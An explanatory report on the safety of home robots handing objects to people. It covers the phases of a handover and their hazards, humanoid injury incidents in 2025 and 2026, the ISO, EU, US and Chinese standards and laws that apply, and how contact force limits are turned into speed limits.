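# Training and testing home robots to hand objects to people safely

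## What happens in a handover and how it can injure someone

In a handover, a giver passes an object to a receiver. This is one of the harder household jobs for a robot to do safely. A robot that vacuums or folds laundry can keep its distance from people, but to hand someone a cup it has to come within arm's reach, hold the cup at the same time as the person, and let go at the right moment. Research on the problem goes back at least to the 1990s, according to *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback* (2016). The problem matters more now that companies have begun to sell humanoid robots for homes.

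*Object Handovers*, a review of the field by Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues (2020), divides a handover into two phases. The pre-handover phase lasts until the receiver's hand touches the object. The physical handover runs from that touch until the giver has let go completely. A finer division makes the dangers easier to see, and this section illustrates it throughout with a robot bringing a mug of hot tea to an 80-year-old woman in an armchair.

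### From request to withdrawal

A handover starts with a **request**. The woman asks for tea, or the robot offers it unasked. A misheard request can send the robot to someone who does not expect it, and the fright can harm that person even without contact. On 5 March 2026, a woman in her seventies in Macau was using her phone when she noticed a humanoid robot standing behind her. Lusa (2026) reported that the robot never touched her, but that she felt ill and went to hospital. Researchers who study robots in care homes distinguish physical safety from psychological safety, which means freedom from stress and discomfort. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports interviews which suggest that any unexpected fright could endanger such vulnerable residents.

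The robot's next step is the **grasp**. Where it puts its fingers when it picks up the mug determines what is left for the woman to hold. If the robot takes the handle, she has to hold the hot wall. Ortenzi and colleagues give the hot cup and the knife as examples of objects that a giver must turn the right way round, and they add that a robot may struggle to judge how dangerous an unfamiliar object is. Two forces matter from here on. Grip force is the squeeze that holds the mug, and load force is the share of the mug's weight and pull that a hand carries.

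During the **approach**, the robot crosses the room and extends its arm. When two people hand something over, their hands usually meet about midway between them. If a robot does the same with someone in an armchair, its moving metal hand and a hot drink are at the height of her chest and face. The obvious hazard is that the robot hits her. Engineers call this "transient contact" if it is brief and the body part can recoil. The robot can also tip the mug, or trip and fall. Falls are a particular worry with legged robots, which must balance constantly and may weigh several tens of kilograms.

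**Contact** begins when her fingers reach the mug. They may land on the handle or slip between the mug and the robot's fingers, where a tightening grip can trap them. Sustained pressing or clamping is called quasi-static contact, and unlike in a blow, the finger cannot recoil. A hand with several jointed fingers can trap a finger in many places, compared with one for a two-jaw gripper. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of multi-fingered hands, found no standard that covers their pinch and crush hazards.

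Then the object's weight passes from the giver to the receiver, which is called the **load transfer**. When two people do this, the giver's grip force falls roughly in proportion to the load force, and the giver squeezes a little harder than necessary so that nothing slips. Ortenzi and colleagues conclude from these measurements that the giver is responsible for the object's safety and the receiver for the timing. If a robot holds on too long, it can pull the woman forward, or she can pull harder and harder until the mug comes free and she tips back.

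In *Force-Controlled Balance Perturbations Associated with Falls in Older People*, Sturnieks, Menant and colleagues (2013) attached a motorised cable to the waists of 242 people with a mean age of 80 and pulled for about half a second at a time. On average, it took a forward pull of 50 newtons or a backward pull of 46 newtons to make them step to stay upright. A full mug weighs only about 6 newtons, too little to threaten anyone's balance, but a robot arm that can lift five kilograms could pull someone off balance if its grip sticks. The comparison is rough because the people in the study were standing, could all walk 400 metres unaided, and were pulled at the waist. Someone sitting well back in a chair is much steadier, but someone perched on the edge with an arm stretched out may not be.

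The **release** is the moment the robot opens its hand. If the robot does this before the woman has securely taken the mug, it has made a false release, and the tea spills into her lap. The mistake is easy to make. A common rule is to let go when a force sensor in the wrist registers an upward pull on the object. But Li, Shao and Hsu (2026) point out in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* that a hand brushing the object from below produces the same signal.

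The last phase, **withdrawal**, gets less attention than it deserves. The robot's fingers are still around the mug when they open, and they can catch the handle, a sleeve or a finger as they pull away. The woman is now holding a full mug and concentrating on it, so a bump that would have been trivial a minute earlier can spill it.

### Which hazards matter most

Burns decide the top of the ranking, so the tea deserves a closer look. Log (2017), in *Modeling Skin Injury from Hot Spills on Clothing*, calculated what happens when hot water soaks the cotton over a person's thigh. The calculation follows heat from the wet cloth into the skin and adds up the injury at the basal layer, the bottom of the outer skin, as a damage index:

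Ω = −ln(C/C₀)

Here C₀ is the number of undamaged cells before the spill and C the number after it. At Ω = 1, about 36% of the cells are intact. Log uses 0.53 as the threshold for a superficial burn and 1.0 for one that reaches the outer part of the dermis, the layer beneath the epidermis. The index was 0.227 for water at 80 °C, 0.973 at 85 °C and 4.267 at 90 °C. It increases this steeply because the rate of damage rises exponentially with skin temperature.

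Two other results matter for older people, who tend to have thinner skin and often cannot jump up and pull wet fabric away as a younger person would. Most of the damage built up in the first few seconds. Removing the cloth after 2.5 seconds cut the index from 0.973 to 0.475, but removing it after 5 seconds cut it only to about 0.83. With an outer skin layer of 40 micrometres instead of 50, the index rose to 1.209.

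Spilled coffee can cause a serious burn even below the temperatures at which Log's model gives one. *Impact of Very Hot Drink Consumption Habits, Age, and Sex* lists coffee at 66 to 77 °C about two minutes after preparation, which is below those temperatures, but Log modelled the smallest possible spill, with just enough water to wet the cloth. Cotton one millimetre thick holds less than a litre per square metre, so soaking up a 250 ml mug would take a patch more than half a metre long and wide. In a lap the coffee pools, and the extra liquid keeps heating the skin. The firefighters' union IAFF warns that liquid at 60 °C can cause a serious burn in five seconds or less, and other IAFF guidance gives three seconds.

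Corewell Health, a hospital group in Michigan, describes an older woman who heated water for tea, sat down and spilled it on her lap. She did not tell her son. Two days later he called an ambulance, and she needed a skin graft. In *Epidemiological and clinical characteristics of older adults with burns*, Wu, Xi and Xie (2023) report that 40.8% of 2,554 burn patients aged 60 or over at a hospital in Wuhan had scalds.

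Ortenzi and colleagues name most of the hazards above but do not rank them. The order in the table below is a judgement for this one case, and another reader could reasonably swap neighbouring rows. It is based on three questions that safety engineers commonly ask about a machine: how bad the injury is likely to be, how often the person is exposed to the hazard, and whether she can get out of the way once things start to go wrong.

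| Rank | Hazard | When | Severity | Exposure | Chance of avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hot tea in the lap | Approach to withdrawal | High: may need a graft | Every hot drink | Very low |
| 2 | Robot falls on her | Whenever it stands near the chair | High: fracture or head injury | Every visit, though falls should be rare | Very low |
| 3 | Pull that unbalances her | Load transfer to withdrawal | High if she falls | Every handover, less if she sits well back | Fair: she can let go, but may spill the tea |
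| 4 | Blow from the arm or the mug | Approach, withdrawal | Moderate, high at the eye | Every handover | Low if the arm is fast |
| 5 | Clamped finger | Contact to withdrawal | Moderate | Every handover | Low once the grip closes |
| 6 | Startle | Request, approach | Usually slight, but can set off a spill or fall | Every arrival | Low |
| 7 | Mug drops or breaks | Grasp to withdrawal | Slight: bruise or cut | Every handover | Fair |

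The hot spill ranks above the falling robot because a few degrees of tilt or a hand that opens half a second early can cause a spill, whereas a fall requires the whole machine to fail. The ranking depends on the object. With a kitchen knife, a cut moves from the bottom row to the top and the spill no longer applies. With a full saucepan, the dropped load itself becomes a serious hazard.

The hazards also affect one another. A startled woman can jerk her arm and knock the mug. A robot that holds on firmly to prevent a spill makes a tug more likely. An indirect handover, in which the robot puts the mug on a table and the woman picks it up when she is ready, avoids several of these hazards at once. Because the two never hold the mug at the same time, they can't pull against each other, and her fingers are much less likely to be clamped. She has to be able to reach the table, though, and the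 robot still has to come close without falling over or frightening her.

### What a home adds to a factory

Industrial robots have mostly worked in fenced cells, doing the same job on the same parts. Safety there depends mostly on the fence, which keeps people out of reach while the robot moves, so how hard the robot could hit hardly matters. Homes have no such fences, and a robot has to be within a person's reach to hand them something.

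Home users also differ from factory workers. A factory can train its workers, give them protective clothing and keep everyone else out, but a home user may not have read any instructions and may have poor eyesight, a tremor or dementia. In its burns guidance for care providers in Hertfordshire, England, HCPA warns that some people cannot react quickly enough to prevent an injury, and lists recent hot-drink scalds in the county that needed treatment.

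Children face a risk of scalds that has little to do with the robot's aim. In a study of hot-drink scalds in children reported by the University of Queensland (2017), most cases involved a child pulling a cup down over themselves, and a supervising adult was usually within arm's reach. An adult in the room is therefore weak protection. A robot recreates this situation if it carries tea at the height of a toddler's hands or puts a mug on a low table. In the UK, The Scar Free Foundation's *SafeTea relaunched following rise in hot drink burns among children* (2025) reports a 16.4% increase in children admitted to hospital with hot-drink burns, based on figures covering 2022 to 2024.

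Pets and clutter are mostly a hazard while the robot approaches. A cat underfoot, a rug edge or a walking stick against the armchair can trip a legged robot or block its arm's planned path. Furniture also makes contact worse, because a hand resting on an armrest can't recoil from the robot's arm as it could in open air, so it is clamped rather than just struck.

### Programmed routines and learned policies

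Whether a robot can handle any of this depends on how it chooses its movements. The older method is a programmed routine, in which an engineer specifies the steps and the conditions for moving from one to the next. *Human-Robot Collaboration in Microgravity* (2020) describes one for a robot that takes an object from a person. The robot extends its arm, signals, detects the object and closes its gripper. It then measures the gap between the jaws once they stop. If the gap is above a set threshold, the program registers a successful grasp and the arm moves away. If not, the gripper reopens and the robot signals that the transfer has failed.

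Anyone can read such a routine and see that a finger between the jaws would also leave a gap above the threshold. An engineer can then add another check, but the routine handles only the situations somebody has thought of. Early handover controllers, for instance, generally assumed that the object would stay still once both the robot and the person were holding it, but people keep moving.

A learned policy is a neural network trained to turn camera images and other sensor readings into robot movements, without anyone programming the steps. In imitation learning, engineers train the network to reproduce recorded demonstrations, often made by a person steering the robot from a distance (teleoperation). In reinforcement learning, the network learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, such as a point for each mug that arrives upright. The largest learned policies are vision-language-action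 models (VLAs), which take images and a spoken or written instruction ("bring her the tea") and output movements.

Learned policies are attractive for homes because they can often manage a mug, a chair or a room that appeared in none of their training data. But they have no explicit rule for when to open the hand. Whatever determines the moment of release is spread across millions or billions of numbers set during training, which an engineer cannot inspect the way one inspects a threshold. If none of the demonstrations included a receiver with a tremor, there is no simple way to predict what the robot will do when it meets one, so engineers have to test that case many times.

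How many times depends on how rare a failure has to be. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of those would be harmless in a living room. To guard against the rest, developers usually pair the network with fixed limits on speed and force that it cannot override.

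### Injuries by humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026

Humanoid robots have already hurt people, mostly at public shows in China. Most of the known cases involved robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. Several of the cases below come from the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which uses AI to summarize news reports. These summaries are good evidence that an incident happened, but weaker evidence of why.

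The worst injury, which also has the clearest cause, happened on 12 November 2025, when a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten visit. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. According to 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News), in *湖北一5岁女童看表演被机器人踢掉4颗门牙* (2026), the museum said the session was a training rehearsal, not a scheduled show, and blamed the operator for misjudging the safe distance and giving the robot the wrong command.

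中国新闻周刊 (China News Weekly) described that case and two others in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). In February 2026, a robot about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path at a shopping plaza in Chengdu and knocked down an elderly spectator, who suffered soft-tissue bruising. In June, a robot doing a martial-arts routine in Urumqi kicked a boy in the stomach. None of the three sites had a physical barrier. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, the Urumqi kick happened on 1 June and its exact cause has not been established. In March 2026, a robot dancing in a Shaanxi mall hit a child in the face with its arm. It had not detected the child and kept dancing, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi*.

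Another group of injuries happens when the robot loses its balance. The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 that fell over in front of a crowd in February 2026 and bloodied a man's nose as it thrashed on the ground. According to The Blaze, the man was probably the robot's owner and was trying to grab it. The OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), dated 2 May, describes an earlier case in which a larger model flailed near an engineer during a test until somebody cut the power, and attributes it to badly tuned balance software. People reflexively try to catch someone who is falling, but doing this with a humanoid puts their face next to limbs that may still be moving to regain balance.

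Headlines tend to call it an "attack" when a robot hits someone, but the word explains very little. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026) uses it for a robot that kicked and punched after a customer pushed it. The summary gives no technical cause, and a robot struggling to regain its footing after a shove might look much the same on video. In the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), the robot was copying a person's movements and kicked an engineer who was in the way.

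None of these incidents was a handover. The closest took place at a festival in Tianjin in February 2025, when a Unitree H1 lunged at a spectator who had held out a hand to shake. The OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* attributes it to "a programming or sensor error", which does not establish the cause, and mentions no injury.

For a home robot, the incidents are most useful for the blow, fall and startle rows of the table. They show that current humanoids can injure a bystander just by continuing a movement, and that shows usually protect people by keeping them at a distance, which is impossible in a handover. We can learn almost nothing from them about spills, trapped fingers or early release, because the robots were not handing anything to anyone. They are also weak evidence about learned policies. CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid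 robot* notes that most impressive humanoid displays are still pre-programmed or remotely operated, and in Xiangyang a person made the mistake. The incidents can't be used to calculate an injury rate either, because nobody has published how many hours these robots spend near people, and a kick in front of a crowd with phones is far more likely to reach the news than a scald in someone's living room.

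## Which safety standards and laws cover a robot in a home

To sell the tea-carrying robot, a company must obey the law in each place it sells, and it usually shows that it has done so by following standards, which are technical documents that set out how to design and test a certain kind of product. The main robot standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Its robotics committee, ISO/TC 299, drafts the standards, and the national bodies vote on them.

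Many of the committee's drafters work for robot companies. Roberta Nelson Shea, who convenes one of its working groups, works for the robot maker Universal Robots, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. This is hard to avoid because few people outside the industry know in detail how a robot arm fails, but people who build factory robots tend to know more about factories than homes.

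A product conforms to a standard if it meets every requirement that applies to it. ISO marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". The manufacturer can declare conformity itself or pay a laboratory to certify it. Either way, even a safe product can't conform if it falls outside the standard's scope, the opening clause that lists what the document covers and excludes.

Standards are voluntary until a law or a court gives them legal weight. EU law sets broad safety goals, and the European Commission can list a standard in the EU's Official Journal as one way to meet them. A manufacturer that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that the product meets the goals the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A manufacturer that doesn't follow one must show that its product meets those goals. China has both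 recommended and mandatory national standards, and nobody may sell a product that breaches a mandatory one. In American courts, a standard often serves as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done, but a company that followed it can still lose.

### Industrial robots: ISO 10218

The most detailed rules on contact between robots and people are in ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the complete application, including the gripper, the object it holds and the robot's program.

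ISO 10218-2 now includes most of the rules for people and robots working side by side, which were previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066 (2016). It sets requirements for two methods of protecting people. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it cannot reach a person while moving. Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps it below a biomechanical limit, the highest force or pressure allowed on a given body part. The annex with the contact limits is "informative", ISO's term for guidance.

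The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". ISO explains that only an application can be verified as collaborative. The danger depends on the object, so a buyer can learn little from a "cobot" label about whether the arm can safely hand over a mug.

None of this applies in a home. ISO limits the whole 10218 series to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and admit only "working adults". The scope clause of Part 2 also rules out consumer products for household use, service robots that the public can access, and healthcare of a person. Even in a factory, Part 2 would not fully cover the tea run, because it omits the mobility hazards of an arm mounted on a mobile platform. It also omits loads that are dangerous in themselves. ISO's examples are molten metals, acids and radiating materials, and it is debatable whether near-boiling tea belongs with them. Part 2 gives a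 manufacturer little help with a spill of hot tea, which was the top-ranked hazard in the armchair example.

The scope of ISO/TS 15066, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices -- Collaborative robots* (2016), excluded non-industrial robots but included a note that its safety principles could be useful elsewhere. A home-robot maker can therefore measure contact forces the way the industrial standard describes and tell customers that it did, but it cannot claim that a robot in a home conforms to ISO 10218. The maker would also have to justify the contact limits again for an 80-year-old, since the standard is written for working adults.

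### Home robots: ISO 13482

ISO 13482 does fit the tea robot. The current edition dates from 2014 and covers "personal care robots", which include mobile servants that fetch and carry, physical assistants that support a person's body, and machines that carry people. The European Commission has listed the European version under the EU's existing machinery law, so a robot that conforms to it gets the presumption described above.

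National bodies voted on a draft revision between August and November 2024, and ISO registered the final draft on 24 July 2025. The final ballot normally takes eight weeks, but in June 2026 the project page for ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still showed it in the approval phase. ISO does not appear to have published it by early December, so the 2014 edition remains the valid one.

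The 2024 draft revision of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, widens the standard from personal care robots to service robots in general, both at home and at work, although details may have changed since. It drops the clauses on machines that carry people and still excludes robots that count as medical devices. A manufacturer's claims about its robot can therefore matter as much as the robot's design. An arm sold to fetch drinks falls under ISO 13482, while a similar arm sold to compensate for a patient's tremor may not.

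The draft treats touch as a normal part of a service robot's work. It defines "allowed contact" as any contact with the robot that the manufacturer permits, and it covers collisions and physical contact during interaction in separate clauses. For the mug handover, the manufacturer would have to decide in advance which kinds of contact to permit. Presumably, the woman's fingers brushing the robot's as she takes the handle would count as allowed contact, and the robot's forearm striking her shoulder would count as a collision.

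The draft defines a "hazardous force" as one that creates an unacceptable risk, but the definition gives no number. How much force is too much depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, in which the manufacturer must consider how severe an injury would be, how likely it is and whether the person could avoid it. A good argument for this approach is that one limit for every person and object in a home would be too strict for some handovers and too lax for others. However, two companies could assess the same handover differently and both claim conformity. The draft offers some protection for frail users. A manufacturer that takes figures from certain older machinery standards, such as the one on how fast people's limbs approach a machine, must consider whether those figures suit the intended users, "especially for elderly people and children".

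Several other clauses address hazards from the armchair example. They cover instability while carrying loads, mental stress, and people's awareness of the robot, which affects whether it startles them. The clause that matters most for a learned policy covers autonomous decisions and actions, with subclauses on design, safeguards, information for users and testing. The draft therefore treats a bad decision as a hazard, as it does sharp edges and hot surfaces. However, none of the many companion standards it requires is on machine learning, so a manufacturer will probably have to work out for itself how to show that a neural network's decisions are safe.

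### Drafts for common requirements and for balancing robots

ISO is also writing ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which covers requirements common to industrial and service robots. It reached its second working draft on 21 April 2026, and the comment period on that draft had closed by June. It will have little direct effect on the tea robot, because its scope excludes service robots that ISO 13482 already covers. ISO 13482 also takes precedence where the two differ, because it is a "type-C" standard, written for a particular kind of machine, while ISO 25874 is a "type-B" standard, which applies across many kinds.

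ISO 25785-1 seems more useful because it deals with robots that must balance, and a robot falling on the woman was the second-ranked hazard. Cutting the power is one of the simplest safety measures for a factory arm, but it can make a robot with "actively controlled stability" topple. According to the ISO proposal at the start of the project, ISO 10218 did not address the risks of mobility and ISO 13482 did not address industrial sites.

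The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will fill that gap only for industry. The June 2026 committee draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, excludes non-industrial settings and refers to standards such as ISO 13482 for household robots. Only the general stability clauses of ISO 13482 therefore cover a humanoid in a living room. Its maker can also borrow requirements from ISO 10218, and from ISO 25785-1 once it is finished.

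### European Union law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must assess a machine's risks, meet essential safety requirements, document how they did so and attach the CE mark. The Regulation exempts household appliances to the extent that EU laws on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them, so a manufacturer must determine whether its robot is a household appliance. The new ISO 13482 evidently treats service robots as machinery, because it includes an annex that links its clauses to the Regulation.

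Under the Regulation, manufacturers can carry out the whole assessment themselves for most machines. However, an independent organisation, called a notified body, has to assess safety components and built-in systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and ensure a safety function. A safety function serves as a protective measure, so its failure may increase the risk.

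Suppose a learned policy, such as a vision-language-action model, moves the robot's arm while a separate conventional program limits the arm's speed and force. The manufacturer can argue that the model needs no outside assessment because the conventional program performs the safety function. This gives companies a reason to keep machine learning out of their safety functions, which many engineers would recommend anyway.

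The argument is weaker for the release. A cap on force does not stop the robot from opening its hand too early. If only the model's estimate that the woman has a firm hold prevents a scald, the model is arguably performing a safety function. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving" either. The term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, which would exclude a network whose training ended at the factory, or it could cover any behaviour that came from training instead of from an engineer's rules. Until the authorities or the courts settle the meaning, a cautious manufacturer would either plan for assessment by a notified body or add a conventional check on the release.

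Some essential requirements apply to self-evolving machines whether or not the learned part ensures safety. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. Where people and machines share a space, the manufacturer must consider psychological stress as well as injury. The most relevant requirement for a handover may be that an autonomous machine should communicate its planned actions in a way people can understand, for instance by words or gestures before it extends its arm.

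The EU's AI Act would have added further duties, but a package of amendments in 2026 took machinery and its AI safety components out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules (Ståhl and Romani, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, 2026). The Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation instead.

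Ståhl and Romani, both trade unionists, say manufacturers can use AI Act standards in the meantime, but object that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. They are arguing for workers, giving the example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person. The point also applies to homes, where residents have no safety representative to press for voluntary measures. It is easy to overstate, though, because the Machinery Regulation's own requirements will apply for most of that period.

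Liability law also puts some pressure on manufacturers after a sale. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It requires a court deciding whether a robot was defective to consider the robot's ability to keep learning.

### United States law

American law imposes fewer requirements before a sale. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, most products need no government approval, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has issued no mandatory standard specifically for home robots. The CPSC's main powers apply once a product is on the market. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it within 24 hours, and the CPSC can seek a recall. A robot sold to treat or compensate for a medical condition may instead count as a medical device, which the Food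 and Drug Administration regulates.

Under the Act, the CPSC must rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own rule if following the standard would adequately reduce the risk and most of the industry is likely to comply. For home robots, the obvious candidate is UL 3300, which covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. UL is an American safety organisation best known for its mark on electrical goods. Its standard addresses fire, electric shock and injury from moving parts. No federal law requires a home robot to meet UL 3300, but retailers and insurers often want a product to have a laboratory's mark before they sell or insure it.

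This system can respond quickly to a robot that has already hurt people, provided somebody reports the injuries, but it gives the first buyers less protection. A learned policy makes the problem harder because the company may release a new version every few weeks, and buyers may learn little about how the updated robot behaves from a certificate based on tests of an earlier version.

### China's planned mandatory standards

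China is moving towards binding rules for humanoid robots, but the work is at an earlier stage than some headlines suggest. In a notice dated 2 December, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) asked for comments by 9 December on plans to write nine mandatory standards. Reports of a "draft ethics standard" refer to one of these nine projects, and the full text is still to come. AiSeek's *China's humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, gives a drafting period of 18 months, which would end in mid-2028.

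Only the ethics standard mentions touch. Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that users would have to actively confirm intimate physical contact before it happens. The robot would also have to keep reminding people that it is a robot, and each machine would carry an identifier that nobody can alter. Stan (2026) adds in *Humanoid robot ethics standard* that the rules are aimed at home care, elderly care, childcare and public services, and that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft them.

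Taking a mug from a robot is unlikely to count as intimate contact, even if fingers touch, but being washed or dressed by one almost certainly would. The published outline doesn't resolve harder cases, such as who confirms consent for a person with dementia, or whether consent given one day still applies the next. Programming a robot to check for consent before a task is simple. It is much harder to ensure that a learned policy stays within what the person agreed to, or stops when they pull away without saying anything.

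For handovers, the planned mechanical safety standard may matter more than the ethics one. In October, China also approved six recommended standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) illustrates them with a task close to the tea run, in which a robot picks up a cup of water, walks two metres and hands it to someone who is sitting down. The standards recommend a top speed near people, but much of the rest concerns performance. A robot should succeed in at least 90% of one-armed grasps of rigid objects and 85% of grasps of soft or fragile ones. E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the part on motion control, calls such figures a minimum. They are useful for comparing products, but a robot that just meets them could fail to grasp one cup in ten, so meeting them doesn't show that it can carry hot tea safely.

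### What each instrument means for a handover

The table is current as of early December 2026. Its entries on learned policies are partly interpretation, especially for draft texts.

| Instrument | Force in a home | What it requires of a handover | What it leaves open about learned policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 (2025) | None: industrial use only | Nothing directly, but makers can borrow its contact limits and test methods | How to apply limits for working adults when a network chooses the movement |
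| ISO 13482 (2014) | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity in the EU | A risk assessment and protection against harmful contact | It predates today's large policies |
| ISO 13482 revision | None until ISO publishes it | The maker decides which contacts to allow and controls the risk of the rest | What evidence shows that a network decides safely |
| ISO 25874 | None: working draft | Nothing directly, since it excludes robots under ISO 13482 | Too early to judge |
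| ISO 25785-1 | None: committee draft, industrial use only | Nothing directly, but makers may borrow its rules on balance | Whether those rules suit a robot leaning towards a seated person |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 for robots that count as machinery | Control of injury and stress, and clear signals of what the robot will do next | Whether a network fixed before sale is "self-evolving", and whether release is a safety function |
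| US consumer law and UL 3300 | The law is binding, UL 3300 is voluntary | No substantial hazard, and prompt reports of defects | How much retesting an updated policy needs |
| China's six humanoid standards | Recommended from 1 April 2027 | Minimum grasp success and a recommended top speed near people | How to show that the remaining failures are harmless |
| China's planned ethics standard | None yet, mandatory once in force | Confirmation before intimate contact, which probably excludes an ordinary handover | How a policy recognises that a person has withdrawn consent |

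## Setting limits for force, pressure and speed

Most of the industrial contact limits that a company might borrow for a home robot come from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the umbrella body of Germany's workplace accident insurers. ISO adopted them in ISO/TS 15066. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) gives pressure limits for 29 points on the body and force limits for 12 body regions.

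### Where the limits come from

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed a small angular plunger against 100 healthy adults and increased the load until the feeling of pressure turned into pain. The limit for each point on the body is the third quartile of the results, so about 75 of the 100 volunteers would already have felt some pain at that pressure.

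The force limits come from a review of 180 publications by DGUV's research institute, which looked for the forces at which the slightest injuries begin, those below grade 1 ("minor") on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. Only the pressure limits started from a pain experiment, although engineers often call the whole table "pain limits".

Both sets of figures apply to clamping. For a blow that lasts less than half a second, ISO/TS 15066 doubles them for most of the body, because tissue tolerates a brief load better than a lasting one. DGUV considers this cautious, since the studies it drew on found factors of two or more.

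A robot has to stay below both limits because force and pressure cause different kinds of harm. Pressure is force divided by contact area, so a narrow edge can hurt the skin with little force. A padded forearm spreads force over a wide area, so it can overload deeper tissue or knock someone over even when the pressure is low. The force limits give older people little protection against being knocked over. They allow a sustained push of 140 newtons to the chest, but in the balance study by Sturnieks and colleagues, a backward pull of 46 newtons at the waist was enough, on average, to make older people take a step.

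The table gives the limits that matter most in the armchair example. Each pressure range covers several points within a body region, such as the palm and the fingertip.

| Body region | Clamping force (N) | Clamping pressure (N/cm²) | Force of a blow (N) | Pressure of a blow (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | 280 | 380–600 |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 | 180–190 | 320 | 360–380 |
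| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | 280 | 240–340 |
| Face | 65 | 110 | No allowance | No allowance |

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that ISO carried these limits over unchanged into the 2025 revision of the industrial standard, where they appear in Annex M of ISO 10218-2, the guidance annex.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

The force of a collision depends on the robot arm's speed and mass when it hits, so the robot's controller can't set it directly. Engineers therefore convert the force limit into a speed limit. Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation, which treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has mass m_R and speed v, the body part has mass m_H and is at rest, and the spring is the soft tissue, with stiffness k. Both masses are "effective" masses, meaning the share of the robot's or the body's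 mass that takes part in the collision. A hand has a small effective mass because it can jerk backwards without moving the rest of the body.

As the robot hits, the tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that shared speed is:

v* = m_R v / (m_R + m_H)

The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference is:

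ΔK = ½ m_R v² − ½ (m_R + m_H) v*² = ½ μ v², where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

This energy has gone into the compressed tissue. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k, so the speed at which the force just reaches its limit follows from setting the two energies equal:

½ μ v_max² = F_max² / 2k

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

Suppose the moving parts of the robot's arm weigh 10 kg and it holds a 0.5 kg object. ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's effective mass, m_R, as half the moving mass plus the payload, which gives 5.5 kg. It uses an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm for the person's hand, and 40 kg and 25 N/mm for the chest. DGUV specifies springs with the same stiffnesses for measuring contact forces.

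For the hand, μ is 0.54 kg and the speed limit is 280 / √(0.54 × 75,000), or about 1.4 metres per second. For the chest, μ is 4.84 kg and the limit is about 0.8 metres per second. The chest is softer, so it absorbs more energy before the force reaches 280 newtons, about 1.6 joules compared with 0.5 for the hand. Its limit is still lower because it hardly moves when hit and takes most of the arm's energy, while the light hand moves out of the way.

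The result changes a great deal if the woman's hand is lying on the armrest. The hand can't move away, so the calculation should treat its mass as infinite, which makes μ equal to the robot's 5.5 kg.

| Contact | Force limit used (N) | μ (kg) | Highest speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand in open air | 280 | 0.54 | 1.4 |
| Hand on an armrest | 280 | 5.5 | 0.44 |
| Chest | 280 | 4.84 | 0.81 |
| Face, head against a headrest | 65 | 5.5 | 0.10 |

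The armrest figure covers only the first peak of force. If the arm keeps pressing, the force has to fall to the clamping limit of 140 newtons. The last row uses the clamping limit because there is no allowance for a blow to the face, so its speed is only an illustration, and no standard permits it.

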